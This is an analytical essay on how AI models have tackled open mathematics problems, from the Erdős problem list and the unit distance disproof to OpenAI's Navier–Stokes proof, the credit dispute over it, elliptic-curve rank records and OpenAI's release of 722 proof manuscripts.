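The two approximate figures come from subtraction and assume that every problem is either solved or open. By these figures, the solved total rose by about 145 in ten months, or more than 14 a month. But Bloom also added 112 problems in that time, and some of them may have had known solutions when he listed them, so the rate isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. The number of open problems fell by only 33. Another possible cause of the faster pace, besides AI, is the comment section Bloom added to the site in August 2025. A community formed around it in the same months that the models improved.

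*From Solvers to Research* (2026) sorts AI contributions to the Erdős problems by how much people helped and whether similar work already existed. People contributed significantly in 116 cases and did not in another 118. For 61 of those 118, somebody knew of comparable literature beforehand or found it afterwards. In the remaining 57, AI worked more or less alone and nobody has identified a comparable earlier result.

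The list suited AI companies partly because most of its problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other fields. The problems also vary so much in difficulty that even a fairly weak model might solve a few. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that the AI labs realised a single public collection could serve as a benchmark. Some of the questions became central to whole subfields, while many others attracted little attention and turned out to be easy. Epoch AI points out that the name "Erdős problem" nonetheless makes the collection sound uniform, like the Millennium Prize Problems.

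Hobbyists and small developers keep score the same way. Colin Snyder, who built a system that runs up to 20 AI agents in parallel, displays three totals at the top of his web page: 27 Erdős problems with a proposed solution, no FrontierMath problems and no Millennium problems. The website Conjectures.io, in its catalogue *Open problems* (2026), offers $6,720 each for Lean proofs of many Erdős problems.

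### What a change of status can mean

Feng and colleagues explain that the label "open" on Bloom's site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. A problem can therefore move to "solved" either because someone solves it or because someone finds a solution that was already published, and the total counts both the same way.

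In October 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. Robo Rhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026* reports that OpenAI executives claimed the model had solved them, and that Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation". *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, published the following month, correctly describes the ten as solutions found in the literature. It also lists ten other problems for which the model found noteworthy partial progress that others had already published.

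The literature search was useful because mathematicians had wasted time on problems that somebody had already solved, and a model that can search decades of papers prevents some of that waste. But the executives wrongly presented a good literature search as a discovery. Their claim may also have helped make the list famous, since Feng and colleagues date a sharp rise in attention to the site from this episode.

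Problem 333, about sums of sets of integers, led to a similar mistake two months later. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, were feeding batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They had found that the model made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 and wrote that he believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself.

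A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error, said it was the second time he had made this mistake, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. A proof checker could not have caught the error, because it does not check whether a correctly proved result is already known.

The pair's next success held up better. Problem 728 asks when certain numbers are divisible by others, and its wording left unclear exactly what Erdős meant. Barreto announced a proof on January 4, 2026. After feedback on it, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a new argument, and Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, turned that into a formal proof two days later. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first recognised Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously and for which nobody has found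 an earlier solution. Tao called the result a milestone but noted that the solution was in the spirit of the problem as the website's community had reconstructed it.

The solution to Problem 728 showed that the models had improved, but it added little to mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the problem as open but minor and says it was solved with known methods. In the paper he wrote with Feng and colleagues, Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones. The paper also traces the argument's inspiration to the mathematician Carl Pomerance.

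Problem 1196 mattered more. It concerns how large a primitive set can be. A primitive set is a collection of whole numbers, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Barreto and Price resolved the problem in May 2026 in a paper with Tao, Lichtman and other established mathematicians. According to *LeanMarathon*, the paper also covers Problems 164 and 1217. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check the proofs he gets from the models, so the pair depended on specialists willing to read them.

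These problems all have the same status on Bloom's list, so in a running total, Problem 333, which needed only a reference to a 1977 paper, counts the same as Problem 1196.

### Google DeepMind's two runs

In December 2025, Google DeepMind first ran its Gemini system on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Human graders judged 63 of its answers technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős meant. In their January 2026 paper, Feng and colleagues divide those 13 as follows.

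| What the system produced | Problems |
|---|---|
| A full solution, with no earlier one found | 652, 1051 |
| A solution to one part of a problem, with no earlier one found | 654, 1040 |
| Its own solution, although one already existed | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| A published solution that the website had missed | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

The count of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts. The total of 13 had also started higher. None of these reductions came from a mathematical error. The team expected verification to be the hard part, but spent longer finding out whether a solution was new and whether it answered the right question.

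The team judged that none of the four new solutions was worth a research paper by itself, and that some were no harder than student exercises for someone who knew the literature. Mathematicians working with the AI, however, later generalised the solution to Problem 1051 into a paper. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered Problem 1089. The team thinks such duplication is rare among human results, and suggests it was common here because the solutions were so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a person had found them.

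A company with an interest in good publicity published all this, including its failures. Feng and colleagues credit Tao with advising them to emphasise the figures, and they also warned of "misleading hype and downright misinformation" about AI and the Erdős problems. However, *From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include literature searches and nobody had established that all 700 problems were open.

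A separate DeepMind team avoided most of the checking by requiring proofs in Lean. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, reported in May that their best agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. A basic agent, which alternated between writing Lean and checking it, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest.

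Adamczewski and Bloom went through the nine and found that the count needs some unpacking. The 353 were Lean statements, and several could belong to one problem, either as separate parts or as stronger and weaker variants. The nine successes belonged to seven problems:

- Problems 26, 125, 152 and 846 were unambiguously resolved.
- Problem 741 now counts as solved, but its wording allows several meanings of "density" and one version remains open.
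- Problem 12 remains open because the agent settled only two of its three parts.
- Problem 138 remains open because the agent settled only a variant.

The Lean proofs were correct, but "9 of 353 open problems" suggests that nine problems were fully solved, when only four indisputably were. The team also chose problems because volunteers had already written them in Lean, whether or not they were interesting.

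### The unit distance problem

By spring 2026 some people had concluded that all Erdős problems were trivial and had stayed open only because nobody had tried them. To correct this, Bloom published a list of his top ten on April 16. It included the unit distance problem, for which Erdős had eventually offered $500. OpenAI announced its counterexample about a month later.

To place n points so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart, one can start with a large square grid. Each point away from the edges has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each such point also has 16 others at distance √65, which gives about 8n pairs, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance 1. By choosing numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways, Erdős got about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive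 constant. This exponent is always above 1 but approaches 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as n grows.

OpenAI's model found arrangements that do. A grid point (a, b) can stand for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, so Erdős's grid is a number system. The model replaced it with a sequence of more complicated number systems. Each contains many numbers of size exactly 1, and adding one of these to a point gives another point one unit away. As the systems become more complicated, the count of such numbers grows fast enough to keep the exponent above 1.

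*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified and more general version of the argument. Its explicit exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the paper's nine authors, soon raised the exponent to 1.014114, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026). The best known upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3, so its true value remains unknown.

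In the same article Bloom says the right question about an AI proof is whether it has taught anyone something new, and for this one he answers "a moderated yes". The counterexample showed that deep number theory has much more to offer this branch of geometry than people had suspected. But it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Timothy Gowers at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. He could imagine a machine finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, although he does not say that this happened.

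Bloom also explains why people had missed the disproof. To find it, someone who knew the relevant number theory well would have had to spend a lot of time trying to disprove a statement that Erdős firmly believed, using a generalisation that looked unpromising. The model had the necessary knowledge and could be run for long enough to try this approach.

Other mathematicians put the result to use at once. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites a public discussion of the best possible exponent that began the day after the announcement. A week after the announcement, Senger released an unfinished attempt to lower the upper limit because interest in the problem had surged. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which proposed that adding and multiplying pairs from any set must produce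 either many different sums or many different products. They found sets for which both grow more slowly than predicted. The version for whole numbers is still open.

This case suggests that pursuing a headline result can also advance understanding. OpenAI went after a famous problem, and mathematicians gained a method they could use elsewhere. The nine mathematicians who rewrote the proof did much of the work of making it understandable. A formal version of the result, by contrast, runs to 1.2 million lines of Lean, according to Epoch AI, while the original written proof was 18 pages.

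### The hard core of the list

The 68 problems that Bloom later chose for FrontierMath Erdős are close to the core he had hoped to uncover. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard by August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 in the official test and three more when Adamczewski and Bloom made extra attempts with larger budgets. One of these three was Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The extra attempts raised the total computing cost from about $20,000 for the official test to more than $220,000.

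By October 29, 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to the benchmark page for Adamczewski and Bloom's paper. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. AI's targets can no longer be fairly described as easy and forgotten, as they could in January, because Bloom chose these problems for their interest and difficulty, and a quarter of them were solved within about two months.

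Mathematicians' understanding has not kept up with these results. Bloom wrote informal explanations of Astra's first five solutions, but he and Adamczewski call them placeholders until experts prepare proper papers. While trying to follow the disproof of Problem 1, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. He and Adamczewski also note that their test measures only problem solving, not the ability to ask questions, for which Erdős was just as famous.

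### Who left and who joined

Noga Alon of Princeton, who by his own count has answered dozens of Erdős's questions, no longer works on them. He told Quanta Magazine that "there is no point anymore" now that AI can solve them. This resembles Thurston's account of foliations, in which many theorems from one source discouraged everyone else. But Alon gave up only one kind of problem, and he expects many and perhaps most good mathematicians to use AI. Tao has also stepped away from the Erdős community, but according to the magazine he did so to focus on getting work done, so his departure is poor evidence that AI drives mathematicians out.

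Some of the experts have moved to the AI companies. Jacob Tsimerman, who also co-wrote the unit distance article, announced on the day he received the Fields Medal in July 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. Alon suggests that mathematicians may go not only for the good pay but also because "this is where the action now is".

People with little or no formal standing in mathematics also began contributing. Wouter van Doorn works for a customer service company and almost finished a master's degree in mathematics. In November 2025, without using AI, he posted progress on Problem 1102. When Tao objected in the comments, van Doorn defended his argument and persuaded him. He now says that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers. He digests what the model produces, then simplifies and generalises it, and he finds that the resulting proofs are easier to read.

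Van Doorn put more effort into explanation when he had a faster source of proofs, unlike the researcher in the earlier example, who follows the profession's rewards and shifted the other way. Van Doorn probably did this because he doesn't need theorem-credits. He does mathematics because he enjoys it, and compares himself to someone who plays the piano and doesn't want to buy a machine that plays it better.

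Not everybody takes that care. Bloom describes a growing number of papers of 100 to 200 pages in which the author had an AI model find, check and write up the proof. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he says. Such papers add to the work of the few people able to judge them, a problem that also arises far beyond this website.

The evidence that attention moved to Bloom's list is strong. Two DeepMind teams and OpenAI worked on it, and newcomers organised their efforts around it. It is much less clear that this drew effort away from more valuable mathematics. Some of the newcomers, like Price, were not doing research before, so most of their work did not displace other research. Nobody has recorded what Alon does with the time he used to spend on Erdős problems, or what the companies' mathematicians would otherwise have worked on.

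There is also no controlled comparison between the Erdős problems and a similar collection of open problems that AI companies have ignored. A useful study would track how many people worked on each collection and what they published, including explanations and new questions as well as solutions. Without one, it is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of the Erdős problems website, which had made forgotten problems easy to find and discuss before the companies took an interest.

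## The race to solve the Navier–Stokes problem

Bloom's list includes both famous and forgotten questions, but the seven Millennium Prize Problems are all famous. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that supports mathematical research, announced them in 2000 and offered a million dollars for solving each one. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, a week after hearing a rumour that its rival Anthropic had solved two.

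### What the problem asks and what the prize requires

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow. They apply Newton's second law to a fluid whose velocity at each point is u:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. On the right, νΔu stands for viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion, −∇p for differences in pressure, and f for any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. A flow that starts out smooth might stay smooth for ever, or its speed might grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or a blow-up. A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so a blow-up would mean the equations had stopped describing it.

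Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem. It allows four routes to a solution, as *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. Versions A and B say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Versions C and D say that a smooth outside force can make a flow blow up, and OpenAI proved these two. But people usually describe the problem as asking whether a fluid can blow up by itself. The fluid in OpenAI's proof starts at rest and would stay at rest without the force, so the proof doesn't settle that question. This case differs from the misread Erdős problems, though, because the official wording plainly allows a force and Fefferman says he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

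Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution can win the prize only after it appears in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. To judge acceptance, the institute may consider how much independent researchers have written about the solution and how good their work is. It also considers whether the solution depends crucially on ideas that someone else published earlier, and may give that person a share of the money. The prize therefore rewards a good part of what Tao calls digestion, and a Lean certificate alone is not enough to win it.

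### The method both teams built on

A mathematician can easily find a force f that makes the equations blow up if f can be as irregular as the flow. They can choose any flow that blows up, put it into the equation and call whatever is left over f. The prize requires f to be smooth, so the other terms must cancel almost exactly even as they become enormous. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a flow that achieves this, a vortex that spirals inward and grows long and thin, speeding up as it shrinks while its energy stays finite.

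Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Spain, had developed a strategy for building such flows. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, most researchers were using computer simulations to find a promising flow and then accounting for every possible numerical error. Martínez-Zoroa instead developed methods that needed no computer, beginning with his 2021 doctoral dissertation. He and Córdoba combine an infinite sequence of layers, each harmless, into a flow with a singularity.

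By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to a rough one, so the method did not yet meet the prize's conditions. Scientific American calls the force term an often-overlooked piece of the equations. Few others were trying to win the prize this way.

### Eleven months and 88 hours

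Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up this approach in 2025 with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Buckmaster describes the work as a personal collaboration outside their employers' control. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Progress was slow for most of a year, and then everything happened within about three weeks.

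| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge prove that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force |
| August 22 | Lean confirms their proof |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears the rumour and sets its agents to work on every open Millennium problem |
| September 5 | The agents finish a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the start |
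| September 6 | GPT-6 Astra completes the Lean version after 17 more hours, and OpenAI contacts the pair |
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge release their results shortly before midnight |
| September 8 | OpenAI announces its proof about 12 hours later |

Contrary to the rumour, Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved any Millennium problem. They believed they had a proof of an easier variant of the Navier–Stokes problem, but Lean had not finished checking it.

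OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem, along with some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. The company then took agents off the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler proof and set them to work on Navier–Stokes. It also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents running at once.

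The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model writes) across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who dealt with the pair, estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at that price, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

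Bubeck told Alpöge that the model had needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. Both accounts are partly right. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck explains that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so the staff could not have contributed much of the mathematics. But the staff decided which problems to attack, when to move the agents and which ideas to pass on.

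### What each side says

When OpenAI contacted the pair on September 6, it expected that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It offered to release the results at the same time and to recognise their priority. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI then made two proposals. The pair could publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish its Navier–Stokes proof the next day, or Buckmaster alone could write a paper presenting OpenAI's proof and crediting its model. He declined both.

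Buckmaster also says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck denies ever trying to take Alpöge's name off his own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be its author. When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career, which Buckmaster describes as a threat. Bubeck has apologised for his wording and says he retracted it on the spot. These were private conversations, and no independent inquiry has tested either version.

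The disagreement about data is more serious for other researchers. Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Buckmaster says he does not know whether it happened.

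He also questioned whether OpenAI had learned of the research direction from the pair's work, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the two approaches appear to be different. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports Bubeck's claim that OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem in a totally different way, but adds that its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

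The similarity could easily have an innocent explanation. The European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, and cites their papers. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI says it assigned all four official versions of the problem, including the two with a force. The agents could therefore have found the idea in the published literature, though this doesn't prove that they had no other source. TNW suggests that the agents' logs and details of the pair's Codex accounts would help to settle the matter. The account details are relevant because OpenAI's rules on training differ between personal and business products.

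Neither side disputes who proved what. OpenAI credits Buckmaster and Alpöge with the forced Euler result and claims Navier–Stokes for its own system.

### What the prize list did

OpenAI's staff took every open problem from a 26-year-old list, added a few others, and concentrated on the one where the agents seemed to be making progress. They did not start from a question about fluids. The listed problems were famous and had exact official statements, which made success easy to check and to announce.

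The rumour partly explains why OpenAI tried the Millennium problems when it did. Altman said that OpenAI "were curious if ours could do it too" after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved one. The new model's sudden improvement was another reason, so the company would probably have tried these problems before long anyway.

OpenAI spent several times the million-dollar prize on computing and does not intend to claim it, so the money can't have been the motive. It says it published the result to report on the progress of its models. The Clay Institute's conditions, which make a prizewinner wait at least two years while other mathematicians study the proof, therefore did not constrain OpenAI. It got publicity immediately, with 73 million views of its post on X within five days.

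Rushing made Buckmaster and Alpöge's papers worse. They had a correct, machine-checked Euler proof in August and wanted time to make it readable. Buckmaster called the first version he saw from a language model "the most horrendous I have ever read". Once they heard that news of their progress had reached OpenAI, they felt they had to publish early, and he apologised that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop". This is effort diversion, since the weeks they had meant to spend on explanation went into getting the result out. They can still rewrite the papers, so the loss may be temporary. We can't tell from one episode how much races usually harm quality, but researchers have measured this in other sciences.

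OpenAI's effort did, however, settle a question that had been open for about 90 years. The answer would have surprised most experts ten years earlier, when, according to Córdoba, nobody believed Navier–Stokes had a singularity. The race also drew attention to his and Martínez-Zoroa's work, which had been outside the mainstream. Fefferman calls the two the heroes of the story.

### Tao on scarce problems

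On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) posted an argument that good open problems may become scarce. Anyone can invent as many problems as they like, but most are too easy or too hopeless to learn from, or have answers that would probably lead nowhere, such as the 10^10^10th digit of pi. Tao compares this to a country surrounded by ocean that runs short of drinking water. He thinks AI is now using up the fruitful problems without renewing them.

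Difficulty used to help mathematicians recognise a promising problem. Tao argues that AI has flattened the differences in difficulty across many areas, so difficulty is no longer a useful guide there. Problems that AI can't solve certainly still exist, but there is no clear boundary between them and the ones it can. He blames this partly on how fast the technology changes and partly on AI companies, which he says refuse to disclose their failures or how they achieved their successes.

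OpenAI's announcement only partly fits that complaint. The company described its process in some detail and admitted that it had tried all the open Millennium problems. But about 170 billion of the 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the Euler result was the only result from that work that OpenAI reported in the announcement. The other results would be useful to a mathematician choosing what to work on, even if they were all failures.

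Finally, Tao argues that researchers could become more secretive. If finding a promising problem is now the hard part, and a rumour can prompt a huge AI effort to solve it before the people who found it have finished, then researchers have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. He warns that this would reverse centuries of open science. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw may be enough for others to set their agents looking for it.

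### Whether mathematicians now share less

Two weeks later, Auffinger (2026) reported in *Open problems, open mathematics* that colleagues had told him they would no longer post on arXiv, the public server where mathematicians share papers before publication. He now advises his own students to be extra careful about sharing unfinished work. He has also seen trainees post rushed papers because they feared that others would quickly carry out strategies outlined in earlier work.

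So fear of losing a race makes some people publish less and others publish too soon. Buckmaster and Alpöge did both, keeping quiet for months and then releasing papers they were unhappy with. Tao's argument predicts the silence, but rushed publication may turn out to be just as common, and it does more harm to explanation than to openness. Auffinger describes only his own circle in the few weeks after a bitter public dispute, and he gives no numbers. A count of new papers, talks and published problem lists before and after September would be a much better test.

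Secrecy might not work well anyway. It did not protect Buckmaster and Alpöge, whose news leaked in garbled form, which probably made OpenAI more eager. Mathematicians who want AI help also have to show their drafts to companies that might compete with them. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) calls this "an egregious conflict of interest", because the companies have unlimited resources and models that their customers can't use. And if Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had kept their strategy to themselves, neither team could have built on it. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice if he and Córdoba had finished the work themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

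Auffinger and Buckmaster both expect new problems to keep arising, largely from other sciences. Auffinger says many of the questions he hears from biologists need new mathematics. For example, attempts to understand how gene frequencies drift over time helped inspire new kinds of random processes. Buckmaster points to physics, where many successful theories still lack a rigorous foundation. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma spent years deriving the Boltzmann equation, which describes a gas, from the motion of colliding spheres. Buckmaster hopes language models will make similar derivations possible for theories where the work would be too difficult to do by hand.

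This is a good reply to the concern about the supply of questions, and AI could well increase that supply faster by helping mathematicians learn enough biology or physics to see new ones. It does less to address the concern about secrecy, since a team that found a good question in biology could lose it to 10,000 agents just as easily. Obscure questions are somewhat protected, though, because solving one would bring a company little publicity.

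Buckmaster thinks the race to be first to solve famous problems is over. He wrote that if a machine certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians would still want to know why the hypothesis was true. His collaborator released such a proof thirty days later.

Auffinger would rather change the incentives than rely on individual restraint. He cites the Human Genome Project, whose Bermuda Principles called for the rapid public release of DNA sequences, and a later agreement meant to secure recognition for those who produced the data. He admits he doesn't know what the equivalent for mathematics would be. Fields medallists later made their own concerns public in a declaration.

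### The race for elliptic-curve ranks

The target of a second race that autumn was a single number. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, and number theorists study its rational points, where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. The curve y² = x³ − 2 passes through (3, 5). The tangent line there meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), and drawing more lines and reflecting the points gives infinitely many others. Every rational point on this curve comes from (3, 5) in this way, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

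Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that raising the record from 28 to 29 took more than 18 years. Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell then raised it twice within days. Both know the field well, but they used a relatively simple prompt and a version of Claude that isn't available to the public.

| Rank at least | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | August 2024 | Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
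| 30 | August 20, 2026 | Alpöge and Howell, with Claude |
| 31 | August 23, 2026 | Alpöge and Howell, with Claude |
| 32 | by October 17, 2026 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

The August 2026 dates are when the curves appeared on a public website, according to Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #273* and *curve #302*. A user called "ranksunbounded" submitted the first. The site also keeps records for the smallest known curve of each rank, so a curve can set a record without having the highest rank. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) announced the rank-32 curve, which was entry 4239. If the site numbers its entries in order, it gained almost 4,000 in eight weeks. Many of these may have been easy to produce, but people were clearly working on the contest.

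Cheating in this contest is hard. For example, Andrej Dujella's record page *Rank ≥ 32* lists 32 points on the curve, and anybody with suitable software can check that they are independent. It is less clear how much a new record adds to understanding. It shows that any limit on ranks must be at least that high, but no list of examples, however long, could show that there is no limit. Records do sometimes contribute to theory, and Quanta Magazine wrote that the 2024 curve exposed a debate over what mathematicians think they know about the subject.

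In *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*, Mackenzie (2026) reported another controversy involving OpenAI, over progress towards the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

A numerical record can be beaten repeatedly, which matters for Tao's argument because a famous problem can be solved first only once. After Alpöge and Howell set their record, other teams could still work on the same question with a slightly higher number to beat, and the previous record-holders beat it within two months. Nobody can do that with Navier–Stokes, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa can no longer be the first to finish what they began.

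## Proofs released faster than mathematicians can absorb them

OpenAI announced its unit distance counterexample in May 2026 and followed it in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On September 21 it said that one model had resolved more than 100 open problems, and on October 6 it released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Six weeks later Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Computers can check proofs at this rate if they are written in Lean, but people can't read them that fast, so mathematicians may now know for months or years that a theorem is true before anybody understands why.

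### The October release

The manuscripts cover most areas of mathematics. Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released them on the recommendation of an advisory group that includes Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Most of the figures below come from *On mass-produced math* (2026) by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, who went through the release in its first four days. The count of Lean proofs comes from Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

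| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 |
| Problems OpenAI counts as fully solved | 63% of the 372, or about 234 |
| Problems solved only in special cases | 27% of the 372, or about 100 |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78 |
| Manuscripts whose main result has a Lean proof | 300 of 719 |
| Computing cost per result | very roughly $100 to $1,000 |

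The model therefore got a publishable result on about 9% of the problems and a full solution to about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, though the problems may have been easier. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complains that OpenAI hasn't disclosed its failure rate or how it chose the problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, OpenAI did give the total of 4,000, which partly addresses the first complaint. But only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

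The proofs were cheap to produce. Even at $1,000 each, 372 results would cost less than $400,000, whereas OpenAI spent several million dollars on its Navier–Stokes effort. The most celebrated result, on the Riemann hypothesis, probably cost much more than the others, because OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function have real part exactly 1/2. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier work had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it an intermediate result that nobody imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis.

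Specialists in other fields were just as surprised. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in group theory on the list. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal".

The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that hardly anybody had understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career trying to prove one of the results, the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard approximation method is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP. She found OpenAI's paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She had GPT-6 Astra assemble the claims she needed, which were scattered through the text.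 She also thought people could learn a lot from the paper.

### Errors, duplicates and reuse

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Together these 17 make up about 2% of the release, but few people had read the papers carefully by then, so the true share is probably higher.

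*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that an AI checker called OSVerify checked eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own reviewers had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. Other AI reviewers can be much less reliable. After a mathematician named Tang used GPT-6 Pro to repair a faulty proof, three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the proof.

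Errors matter more when papers depend on one another. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can take any polynomial equation and decide whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other results from the same release, so a reader who wants to trust the conclusion has to digest three papers. Nobody had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have failed. But 419 of the 719 remaining manuscripts had no certificate for their main result. A result can also be certified without anyone understanding its proof. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) says he checked all the release's formal proofs for internal consistency and understood none of them.

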